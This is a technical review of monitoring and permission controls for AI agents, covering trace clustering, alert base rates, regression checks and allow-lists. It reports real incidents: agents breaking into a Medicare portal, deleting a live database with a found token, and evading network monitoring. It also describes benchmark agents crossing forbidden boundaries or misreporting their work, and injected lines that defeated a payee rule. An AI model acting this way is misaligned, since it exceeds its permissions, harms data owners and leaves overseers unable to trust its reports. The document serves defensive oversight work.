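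*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents cross forbidden boundaries when doing so would help them reach a goal. A check of the final result missed 331 of 558 violations, or 59%. In 46 of the missed cases, the agent obtained a secret value through a forbidden action but left it out of its answer. In the other 285, it crossed a boundary without obtaining the value. The count of 285 depends on a language-model judge, so it may not be exact.

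Two tests on customer-service tasks found similar problems. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that received a perfect score (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. This figure overstates the harm, because one frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes more serious cases. A judge flagged 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 had received full marks, and a review confirmed 30 of them. In some, the agent had offered compensation without authorisation or misstated the cancellation rules.

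These are all benchmark results, so the percentages may be very different in everyday use. They still show that a successful outcome is a poor reason to leave a run out.

### Clustering every run

The most direct solution is to cluster all runs, whatever their outcome. Anthropic had already done this for ordinary conversations with Claude, using a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). For each conversation, a language model writes a short summary of one aspect, such as the topic. Clio embeds the summaries, groups them with k-means, names the clusters and arranges them in a tree. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

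One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be coordinated, and the company removed them. Only the repetition revealed the problem, as with Taxi's lookups. Shortly after launching a feature in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations that used the feature, to look for unanticipated risks. Tamkin and colleagues report that this helped the company improve its safety measures, but they don't list the risks Clio found.

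Clio can also show where another monitor makes mistakes. For each cluster, the researchers compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning a language model rated them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged harmless combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and missed translations of sexually explicit text. An operator could compare written rules with a judge in the same way. If the judge rates a cluster as concerning but it rarely triggers a rule, the operator may need to add one.

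Later studies have applied this approach to agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) rated 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy, then clustered them. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But the company could not link its customers' calls into sessions, so it examined each call separately. This can reveal risky kinds of call, but not harm that depends on the order of calls. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 whole sessions of Claude Code, mainly to learn what work people did and whether it succeeded. *TraceDance* (2026) also describes clustering whole sessions, 10,000 from Claude Code and 10,000 from another agent, OpenClaw. Its clusters are based on short phrases describing each task's domain and type, so they again reflect the subject more than the agent's behaviour.

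Including every run also makes rare mistakes harder to find. Suppose the same mistake occurs in 8 of 10,000 runs, and the operator sorts the runs into 36 equal clusters of about 278 runs each. Even if all eight of those runs are in the same cluster, someone who reads 20 of its runs at random has only a 45% chance of seeing the mistake.

Adding only a sample of successful runs to the failed ones takes fewer resources than adding all of them, but the sample has to be large enough. If 0.5% of successful runs contain the same mistake, a random sample of 500 has about an 11% chance of including at least five examples, the minimum cluster size used earlier. A sample of 2,000 has about a 97% chance. The operator can reach the same 97% with only 200 runs by sampling from those with destructive calls, if these make up 10% of successful runs and contain all the mistakes.

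The question for the language model that writes the diagnoses also has to change from "Why did this run fail?" to "What did the agent do that the user had not asked for?", so that it applies to successful runs as well as failed ones.

### Comparing clusters between model versions

An operator can also compare clusters before and after a model update without first deciding which runs failed. If a cluster of repeated deletions grows from 0.2% to 0.8% of runs, someone should read the runs in that cluster.

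Comparing two versions of a model by their failure groups is fair only if the versions do similar tasks. ProbeAgent sorted 72 failures of the model GLM-5 into 35 groups and 11 failures of its successor, GLM-5.2, into 6. Because the number of failures differed and ProbeAgent chose new tasks during each search based on what it had already found, Huang and colleagues warn against treating the group counts as a matched comparison.

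The groups should also have the same definitions for both versions. Huang and colleagues examined nine pairs of agents that differed only in the model version or the surrounding software, and the two agents shared a group in only four pairs. This shows how little two lists of groups may overlap, although the groups are too small to prove that the agents fail differently.

Taxi keeps its cluster definitions when new runs arrive, so each cluster's share can be compared across runs. But its embedding method puts every step in the nearest cluster, however distant, so a new kind of mistake can be labelled as an old one. The operator can reduce this risk by separately clustering new steps that are far from every cluster centre.

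Even a fair comparison of clusters before and after an update shows only what has changed. If both versions of the agent confuse the live database with the test one equally often, the clusters will look the same.

### How many new failure modes clustering finds

No one seems to have independently measured how many previously unknown failure modes clustering finds. Published tests mostly check whether a method recovers categories that people had already defined. Clio, for example, placed 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations in the right category.

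Gupta and colleagues compared the failure modes their method produced with eight that experts had defined for RoboFail. Their method got a coverage score of 1.0, while BERTopic, an established method that clusters embeddings, got 0.625. Adding descriptions from a language model raised BERTopic's score to 0.875. But the researchers used one language model both to create their failure modes and to judge how well they matched the experts' list, which may have favoured their method.

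In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) used language models to create a list of failure modes from each system's own traces. On TRAIL, a set of traces with errors marked by experts, labels from this list agreed with the experts better than labels from TRAIL's own handwritten list (0.682 versus 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers also made lists for six domains. They consider it evidence that no fixed list is enough that two lists shared, on average, only 14% of their combined entries. This is plausible, but one of the three parts of each list is meant to be specific to its domain, so some of the difference is by design.

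A better test would hide ten unfamiliar mistakes in a large set of ordinary traces. One team would look for them with clustering, and another would spend the same number of hours reading traces at random. Without the second team, it is hard to tell whether the clusters helped or people found more mistakes simply because they spent time reading traces.

### Why a single grave event forms no cluster

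Clustering depends on repetition, so it can't identify a serious mistake that happens once. If the snapshot agent deletes the last usable copy of the live database, the call's embedding will probably lie in the middle of a cluster of thousands of harmless deletions.

Waiting for more data is a poor solution because each new example is another database the agent has destroyed. If the mistake happens once in 10,000 runs, the operator would need about 50,000 runs to expect five examples.

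Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Its ordinary analyses make the problem worse by discarding clusters with too few conversations or accounts, because a very small cluster might identify a person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's results, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Anthropic removes the minimum for safety investigations and restricts the results to a small number of staff. An operator who wants to find rare misuse will probably have to do something similar.

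Embeddings become more useful after someone has discovered the event another way. The operator can search for the steps most similar to the bad deletion and look for near misses, such as runs in which the agent requested the same deletion but a permission rule blocked it. The operator can then write a check for future runs. Taxi lets users attach known bad runs to such a check and reports an error if the check doesn't detect them.

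## From an alert to a decision

Suppose an agent completes 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 involve misuse, and a monitor flags 95% of the misuse and 1% of the harmless runs. It raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts are correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours, or almost nine hours for every case of misuse found.

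If p is the share of runs that involve misuse, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.95, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

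A better detection rate barely helps. If the monitor in the first row caught all 100 cases, the share of alerts that are real would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. He imagined a small network with a million log records and two attempted intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring all of them.

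His figures are assumptions, and everyday misuse by agents, which includes plain errors, may well be more common than break-ins. If it occurred in 1 of every 1,000 runs, 8.7% of the alerts from the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would be real, instead of 0.9%. Even then, the operator would face a dilemma that *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

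### Shortening the queue

A second check can remove many false alerts before a person reads them. Suppose a language-model judge reviews the 10,094 flagged runs and confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. About 86 real and 500 false alerts remain, so the share of alerts that are real rises to about 15%. But the judge also rejects nine or ten real cases of misuse, in addition to the five that the monitor missed. The gain will be smaller if the monitor and the judge wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate runs.

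LangSmith Engine, a commercial service that looks for recurring faults in agent traces, also begins with a check that takes little compute. Its maker, LangChain, explains in *How We Built LangSmith Engine* (2026) that a production project can have tens of thousands of traces to review at a time. Engine therefore starts with a skeleton of each trace, which gives the role, tool name, response time and text length for every turn. A small language model screens these skeletons in groups of about 20, and other models then read the suspicious traces in full.

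A skeleton makes loops easy to spot, but it omits the tool calls' arguments, so it can't show that the snapshot agent cleaned up the wrong database. The screener can open the full trace, but nothing in the skeleton would prompt it to. A user's complaint might prompt it, because Engine prioritizes traces with feedback.

A company with fewer runs may not need a filter. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents on a cloud platform. It runs hundreds of times a day and takes several dozen steps each time. Small judge models can score every run within the company's normal budget. The steps they flagged looked plausible and stayed largely the same when a different model judged the runs. But nobody had labelled the runs, so the system's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

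Ranking alerts by severity lets reviewers start with the ones that matter most. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends and assigns a category and a severity. A sensible ranking considers both how likely an alert is to be real and how much harm the agent's action would cause. For example, a 2% chance of a lost database should rank above a 50% chance of a badly formatted report.

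Reviewers may never read the alerts at the bottom of the list. According to LangChain's documentation, if users keep dismissing issues in one category, Engine gradually lowers that category's severity, though never below "low". This makes sense in the company's example, an agent that handles card numbers by design. But if a team has dismissed many alerts about deleting temporary databases, the first alert about deleting a live database may arrive with low severity. Users can edit the preferences Engine has learned, and it would be wise to set the severity of irreversible actions by hand.

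Merging similar alerts can save the most work, since one invalid access token, like the one Taxi found, may cause hundreds of them. However, closing a large group of harmless alerts can also dismiss a real case that was merged into it. LangChain's internal test of Engine deducts points both for merging unrelated failures and for opening a separate issue for every failing trace (Bray and Nargolwala, *IssueBench*, 2026).

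### Auditing the runs that nobody flagged

All of these methods can discard real misuse, and the queue doesn't show how much. To estimate it, the operator can read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If a sample of n runs contains no misuse, the rate of misuse among all unflagged runs is probably below about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

This limit is weak when misuse is rare. A sample of 1,000 unflagged runs with no misuse is still consistent with a rate of 3 in 1,000, or nearly 3,000 missed cases among the 989,906 unflagged runs. The monitor's detection rate could then be as low as 3%. Jarmak (2026) similarly warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review of how to test and operate such agents, that if 2% of items have a defect, a random sample of 100 contains about two, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

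Sampling more heavily where harm is likely gives a tighter limit on the number of missed cases. Suppose 2% of the unflagged runs, or about 19,800, contain a destructive call. If a reviewer checks a random 1,000 of these and finds no misuse, at most about 60 cases remain among them. If the reviewer instead finds two bad runs, each represents about 20 runs in this group, which suggests around 40 missed cases. Combining this sample with one from ordinary runs without applying this weighting would make misuse look more common than it is.

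Reviewers also make mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises earlier research on how people read traces. Participants in three user studies found plain lists of actions cumbersome to check, and a display designed to expose errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. In another study, seventeen developers described their own oversight as spot-checking. The operator can measure how much reviewers miss by secretly adding known bad runs to the audit.

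### A procedure for finding the cause

Once a reviewer has confirmed an alert, someone has to work out what went wrong. Jarmak recommends this procedure:

1. **Read the 20 most recent failed runs from start to finish.** The reviewer takes notes without fixed categories and includes apparent successes if nobody verified the result.
2. **Mark the first upstream failure in each.** This is the earliest mistake that materially changed the run's chance of success.
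3. **Expand to about 100 traces.** These should cover different tasks, outcomes, tools, run lengths and model versions.
4. **Group the notes into five to ten classes.** Frequency helps decide which classes to measure first, but the final priority also depends on the consequences and the cost of repair.
5. **Have a named person sign every consequential cause.** This applies if the cause will determine a repair, assign responsibility, invalidate a test or change how people interpret a result.
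6. **Fix gaps in the trace.** If the trace can't answer a question about the cause, the missing information becomes a new field.

In step 2, the reviewer asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if the agent's step being examined had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same. Suppose the snapshot agent lists `orders` instead of `orders-test`, deletes two snapshots and reports that it has cleaned up the test database. With the correct listing, the agent would not have had the names of the live snapshots, so the listing is a plausible cause. A truthful report would not have prevented the deletions, so the false report is only a symptom.

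The cause may lie even earlier, in the user's instruction. If the user wrote "clean up the orders database", the instruction was ambiguous, and fixing the agent may not help. If the trace doesn't contain enough information to identify the cause, Jarmak recommends leaving it unresolved and recording what was missing.

In this procedure, language models may rank traces and suggest causes, but a person makes the final decision. Jarmak supports this with a 2025 study of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, where the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. These figures are somewhat dated, and AgentForesight, the trained judge described earlier, did much better on the same collection, but it still got the decisive step wrong in more than 40% of cases.

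The evidence for the procedure is thin. Jarmak acknowledges that the way of building categories rests on one observational study and one practitioner's method, and that nobody has tested whether 100 traces is the right number. The signature could also become a formality, like the approval prompts that users accept without reading. Two of Jarmak's other recommendations make this less likely. The signed record should list the evidence, the alternatives considered and the reviewer's confidence, and a rejection should stop the change instead of only recording an objection.

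### What a confirmed failure mode becomes

*Introducing LangSmith Engine* (Tannyhill, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that mishandles questions about cancelling subscriptions in 12% of a week's sessions. Response times are normal, so no conventional alarm goes off. Engine groups the sessions into one issue and traces it to an ambiguous tool description, which leads the agent to attempt a cancellation when users only ask about their options. It then drafts a new description for a person to approve.

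Changing a description or instruction takes little effort, but the model can still misinterpret the new wording. If the same class of failure continues after several such changes and a model update, Jarmak suspects the system needs a structural repair. For the snapshot agent, this could mean credentials that work only on test databases. If the agent also has to manage live databases, the operator could write a sequence rule that lets it delete only snapshots whose names `list_snapshots` returned for the task's database.

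The operator should also create a regression check to detect whether the failure has come back. One kind examines new traces, and it must flag the known bad runs before anyone relies on it. Engine can run a proposed check on the traces behind an issue and report which ones it caught. If the check misses some, Engine can rewrite it and try again.

That test is necessary but too easy, because it contains only bad traces, so a check that flags everything would pass. The operator also needs to know how often the check flags ordinary runs. LangChain's *Find and fix your agent's failures with LangSmith Engine* describes an option that applies a check to past runs before deployment and counts how many it would have flagged. If the failure occurred in 8 of a million past runs and the check flags 3,000, about one alert in 375 will point to a real failure.

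It also makes sense to hold back some bad runs for testing, since repeatedly rewriting the check may fit it to details of the examples. Even if the check catches all eight bad runs in a separate set, its true detection rate could be as low as 69% (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). LangChain's current overview of Engine no longer lists these checks as a step. Engine now adds matching new traces to the issue, so an operator who wants a tested check may have to write one.

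The other kind of regression check tests a new version of the agent before release. Engine can turn each failed run into a test made up of the original request and a few claims that a correct answer must satisfy. *TraceDance* shows how to test a single decision with less computation. One of its tests cuts a real trace at a chosen point after a tool error, and a judge scores the agent's next action. The snapshot agent's operator could cut a trace just after the requested deletion and check whether the new version requests another deletion. This test is safe because the new call doesn't need to be run.

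A collection of tests may become too large to run in full after every change. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses embeddings of earlier runs to choose a smaller set that represents the agent's range of behaviour. A representative set may omit a rare but serious failure, so it should always include tests for destructive calls.

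An issue that stops appearing isn't necessarily fixed. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the next 10,000 runs contain no example. The operator would need about 30,000 runs without the failure to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. Engine automatically closes issues that have stopped appearing and reopens them if they return. This is a sensible way to keep the list short, as long as nobody assumes that a closed issue has been fixed.

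### How well LangSmith Engine works

According to the company's own figures in *New in LangSmith Engine* (Saltzgaber and Tannyhill, 2026), Engine scanned over 60 million traces and found more than 20,000 issues in its first few months. The company also claims that Engine now scores over twice as high on IssueBench as it did at launch in May 2026, and that its repairs score 25% better on public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench.

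IssueBench has 15 synthetic tasks in log analysis, software engineering and customer support. In each task, Engine receives a list of known issues and a batch of traces, some clean and some with inserted faults. It has to find the faults, assign each to a category, and either attach it to a known issue or group it with similar new ones. Bray and Nargolwala stress that the clean traces must contain no hidden faults, which would distort the false-alarm rate.

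LangChain doesn't publish the scores, so "over twice as high" could mean a rise from 20% to 41% or from 45% to 91%. It also doesn't report a false-alarm rate or how many of the 20,000 issues customers confirmed. The improvement is probably real, but the test batches are likely to contain a much larger share of bad runs than everyday use. As the calculation at the start of this section shows, a monitor can do well on such batches and still produce mostly false alerts in production.

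### When to block the call

Once the operator has confirmed a pattern, it can remain an alert or become an inline check. Suppose that a share q of the calls that match the pattern are real misuse. Let H be the harm that an alert after the call would come too late to prevent or repair, and B the cost of stopping a harmless call. Blocking is worthwhile if:

qH > (1 − q)B

For example, suppose only 1% of the deletions that match a pattern are wrong. Losing a snapshot wastes 40 hours of work, and stopping a correct deletion delays it by five minutes while someone confirms it. Blocking saves an average of 24 minutes per matching call and adds about five minutes of delay, so the operator should block. If the mistake were a report saved in the wrong folder, which takes ten minutes to move, blocking would save an average of only six seconds per call. That pattern should remain an alert or go into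 a weekly summary.

The calculation assumes that the person who confirms a deletion reads the request carefully. If the check fires too often, they are less likely to do so, and blocking becomes less useful. The operator can test a new rule by first having it record the calls it would have blocked, without blocking them. This shows how often the rule would fire, but not how the agent would respond to a refusal.

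Some patterns can only trigger alerts because the evidence is incomplete until the run ends, such as when an agent never messages the database team. Blocking patterns that depend on meaning would require a judge fast and accurate enough to run before each call.

Axelsson warns that a more general pattern catches more variations but also raises the risk of false alarms. The operator can therefore use a narrow version of the pattern to block calls and a broader one to raise alerts. For the snapshot agent, the program could block the deletion of any snapshot whose name `list_snapshots` did not return for the requested database, and send an alert when a run contains more deletions than usual.

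## What monitoring and fixed rules each catch

To block a call or raise an alert, the operator first needs a method that can recognise the misuse. The methods also differ in when they produce a result, which usually matters more. An allow-list checks a call before it runs. Sequence rules and learned scores can work before or after the call. Clustering needs several finished runs, so it can only help prevent misuse in later runs.

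### Nine kinds of misuse

The table shows whether each method can recognise the same nine kinds of misuse, leaving aside whether it does so in time.

| Case | Allow-list | Sequence rule | Learned score | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden tool | Yes; the name is enough | Yes, but it needs no history | Unreliable; the call may not look unusual | Only shows repeated attempts |
| One irreversible deletion | Only by banning that deletion outright | Yes, if the trace records approvals | Sometimes; a judge can compare it with the task | No; one event forms no cluster |
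| Repeated deletion after success | No; each call passes | Yes, if the rule has the requested number | Often; a second deletion is usually rare | Yes, after several runs |
| Many small payments that add up | No; each is under the limit | Yes; it keeps a running total | Sometimes; not if batches of payments are normal | Yes, after several runs |
| A payment to an injected payee | Only with a fixed list of payees | Yes, if the trace shows where the account number came from | Sometimes; a judge may notice the planted instruction | Only if the attack recurs |
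| Harmful wording in a permitted message | No; it can't interpret text | No, for the same reason | Yes, if a judge reads the message | Yes, if it recurs and the diagnoses mention it |
| Misuse split across sessions or agents | No; each part passes | Only with a shared history | Only if it scores the sessions together | Sometimes; similar parts may end up together |
| An effect outside the trace | Only by banning the call that causes it | Only if something else records the effect | Rarely; the run looks successful | Only if complaints bring the runs in |
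| A fault nobody foresaw | Only if it needs an unlisted tool | Only if it happens to break an existing rule | Sometimes, if the run is unusual | Yes, if it recurs |

A limit on each payment does not cap an agent's total spending. Suppose an agent may pay up to $1,000 at a time and makes 30 payments of $900 in one day. Every payment passes the allow-list, and the agent spends $27,000. A sequence rule with a daily limit of $5,000 would stop the sixth payment because it would bring the total to $5,400.

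A sequence rule against injected payees is more flexible than a fixed list of suppliers, but an attacker can try to manipulate the history it relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding one line to the text in each flagged run, formatted like account data and naming the attacker as a payee. Their original payee rule then passed 94% of the 403 banking attacks it had flagged. The same change worked on 99% of the 203 flagged emails in the office setting, while mentioning the attacker in ordinary prose never worked. The corrected rule, which relies only on answers to the agent's own lookups, blocked every version they tried, but it would still fail if an attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup. Planted text can't add a name to a fixed list, so a company that pays the same few suppliers every month is probably better off with the list.

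Misuse split between agents is hard to catch because no single trace contains all of it. Suppose one agent copies the snapshot list into a shared document, and another reads the document and emails the list outside the company. A rule against sending emails after reading the snapshot list wouldn't block the email, because the agent that sends it never called `list_snapshots`. To catch this, the operator would have to label the document as sensitive or check both agents against one shared history. Similarly, if three agents may each delete one snapshot, together they can delete three unless the program keeps a single count for the database.

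### What an allow-list guarantees

An allow-list blocks every call to a tool that isn't on it, so an operator doesn't need to estimate a detection rate for those calls. If `delete_snapshot` isn't on the list, the agent can't use it, whatever the agent has read and however good its reasons sound. If a developer later adds a tool that nobody anticipated, such as one that deletes whole databases, the allow-list blocks that too until someone adds it to the list. A rule that only denied `delete_snapshot` would let the new tool through.

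Mistakes in an allow-list are also easier to find than mistakes in a learned score. If the list blocks a call the agent needs, it does so every time, so the operator will probably notice in the first test run. A learned score may cause a false alarm on one run in a hundred for no obvious reason, and on different runs after the next model update.

An allow-list needs little compute and no stored traces, language model or reviewers, because the program only compares each call with the list. It can also refuse a call without creating an alert, so the operator avoids the long queue of mostly false alerts that even a good monitor produces when misuse is rare.

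### Before the call and after it

Other detectors can also prevent harm, but only if they run early enough. When an agent requests a transfer, for example, the program already has the account number and the results of all earlier lookups, so the payee rule gives the same verdict then as it would a week later. If the rule flags the transfer before it goes through, the program can refuse the call, and nobody has to try to recover the money afterwards.

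Some detectors depend on the result of the call, so they need changes before they can run inline. The deletion score, for example, adds points only after a deletion beyond the number requested has run. An inline version would refuse further deletions once the requested number had succeeded.

Kekatos and colleagues measured how early their five general rules fired during the attacks they replayed:

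| When the rules fired | AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
| Only at that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

For AgentDojo, this gives three different limits on what the same rules could prevent:

- An inline check could stop the final harmful call in up to 70.1% of the attacks (52.4% + 17.7%).
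- A live monitor that reads each call after it has run could stop that call in up to 52.4%, because it needs an alarm at an earlier step.
- A review of finished runs couldn't stop any of them, although it would detect the same 70.1%.

The difference is even larger for STAC, where an inline check could stop up to 73.3% of the chains and a live monitor only 11.8%. Each of these chains becomes harmful only at its last step, so there is little to detect before then.

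An early alarm also leaves little time for a person to respond. In the AgentDojo attacks where the rules fired early, the median lead was one tool call, so in at least half of them the next call was harmful. If the agent makes a call every five seconds, nobody can read an alert and stop the next call in time. The program has to pause the run automatically and then ask a person.

These limits are optimistic for two reasons. First, the rules fire on any risky action without an approval, so an early alarm may have been triggered by the user's own task. For example, if an agent pays the user's rent and then pays an attacker, the rent payment triggers the alarm. Stopping the run there would prevent the theft but also leave the rent unpaid. Second, the runs were recordings, so no agent could try another route after a refusal.

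### The Medicare portal

Reviews of finished runs can come very late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that this happened during internal training and evaluation, so it is not an example of everyday use. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, adds that the model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

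The agent's task was to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained non-public access to the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

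| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

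OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, a review it started because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Nobody else seems to have noticed the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an Australian investigation will examine why the government's own systems failed to detect it. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. The review came too late to prevent the breach, but it was still useful because the agency could then fix the vulnerability.

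However, reviewing old runs on this scale is expensive. OpenAI's models are examining about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review covers tests going back to November 2025.

The findings also changed over time. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. An operator who has to report an incident to others should therefore expect to correct the first account, and Kwon now thinks it is better to inform them early with partial information.

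A static allow-list of websites would probably not have prevented this breach. The portal is a public source of official statistics, so a list for a research agent could reasonably include it. The agent also sent its commands through the portal's public reporting interface, so a rule that checked only the site's address would have treated them like any other requests.

OpenAI has since adopted a much stricter fixed rule that blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages. This would have prevented the breach because the agent's requests would never have reached the portal. But an agent can't look up anything the stored copies leave out, which may include figures that a website calculates on request.

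OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and flagged it for urgent staff review. Even if that is right, the agent might have retrieved the files before anyone responded. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that real-time monitoring has since allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is far quicker than 83 days, but the monitoring didn't prevent the hack.

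### A deleted production database

Another incident, this one in ordinary use, happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

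VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent ran into a credentials problem while working on a task in staging, a test version of the system. It found an access token for Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* adds that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but urges some caution about the details because part of the account comes from the chatbot itself.

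The most reliable protection would have been a token that worked only for the test system. Railway would then have refused the deletion, whatever the agent was trying to do. But The Verge reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this kind of access, so the company may have thought it was already protected.

A permission rule on the agent's side could also have worked, but only if it covered how the agent reached the cloud provider, Railway. If the agent used a general tool such as the command line, a rule that named only deletion tools would have missed the call. In that case, the operator would have had to block all connections to Railway or require approval for them.

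Two sequence rules would have applied. The approval rule would have stopped the deletion because nobody had approved deleting that volume. A provenance rule could have refused any credential from outside the task's configuration. It would also have covered harmful uses of the token besides deletion, but it requires a trace that records where the token came from.

A learned judge might have intervened even earlier, when the agent searched for other credentials after a login problem. Such a search is a warning sign, and Anthropic's incident log already contained a similar case. Pausing the run at that point would have prevented the deletion, while reviewing the trace afterwards could only have helped PocketOS start the recovery sooner.

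One call did all the damage, so a detector for repeated deletions wouldn't have helped, and clustering couldn't have found the deletion in advance. If earlier runs had also responded to login problems by looking for other credentials, clustering might have revealed that habit. The loss of the backups is an example of an effect outside the trace, because the agent asked to delete one volume and Railway's system removed the backups with it. A monitor that read only the agent's call couldn't have predicted this without information about how Railway stores backups. Keeping another copy with a different provider would have limited the damage from any mistake of this kind.

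### The case for relying on an allow-list alone

Because an allow-list is certain, cheap and early, an operator might argue that a strict one makes monitoring unnecessary:

1. The program refuses every call that is not on the list.
2. The operator knows what each call on the list can do, and none of them is harmful by itself.
3. A run made up of harmless calls is harmless.
4. Therefore no run can do harm, and a monitor has nothing to find.

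The first premise is sound as long as the agent can't change the program or the list. The second is often doubtful. PocketOS didn't know what its token allowed, and a request to a public statistics portal looks harmless until someone discovers that the portal also runs commands. A company can reduce this problem by testing its tools and credentials, but it can't test every website an agent might visit.

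The third premise fails even if the company knows its tools perfectly. A list of permitted calls doesn't limit their order or number, so a list that permits one deletion also permits fifty. A stricter list has the same problem unless it excludes every call that could contribute to harm.

For some agents, an allow-list is enough to rule out certain harms. If an agent can only search a collection of public manuals and answer questions from them, no combination of its calls can delete data or leak secrets. The agent can still give customers false information, though, and the allow-list will not reveal it.

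### The case for relying on monitoring alone

The opposite argument appeals to operators whose agents do varied work, because a strict list would interrupt them constantly:

1. A good monitor detects nearly all misuse.
2. It does so before the harm, or while someone can still repair it.
3. Whoever receives the alert responds correctly.
4. Therefore strict permissions add nothing except refusals of useful calls.

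The second premise fails for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deletions a year, of which 10 are wrong, and the monitor detects 83% of the wrong ones, the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier on overeager actions. If the monitor reads finished runs, it reports about eight of the wrong deletions, but only after they have happened. A perfect monitor would report all ten, still too late to prevent them.

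The operator could respond by running the monitor before each call. This would make the second premise true for misuse that a detector can recognise in advance, and it would stop about eight of the ten deletions, leaving about two wrong deletions a year. If those two were in the live database, a credential that worked only on test databases would stop both. An inline monitor is itself a permission check, so an operator who relies on one has already accepted that something must be able to refuse a call.

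The third premise can fail too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a cybersecurity monitoring tool at OpenAI on 27 June 2026. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July. The alert came in good time, but the outcome depended on how people interpreted it. A fixed block on the network connections the agents used would not have depended on anyone's judgement that day.

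The argument is much stronger when the agent's actions are easy to undo. If an agent edits documents that keep a full version history, a reviewer can restore yesterday's text in a minute. Asking for approval before every edit would probably take more time than making the occasional repair.
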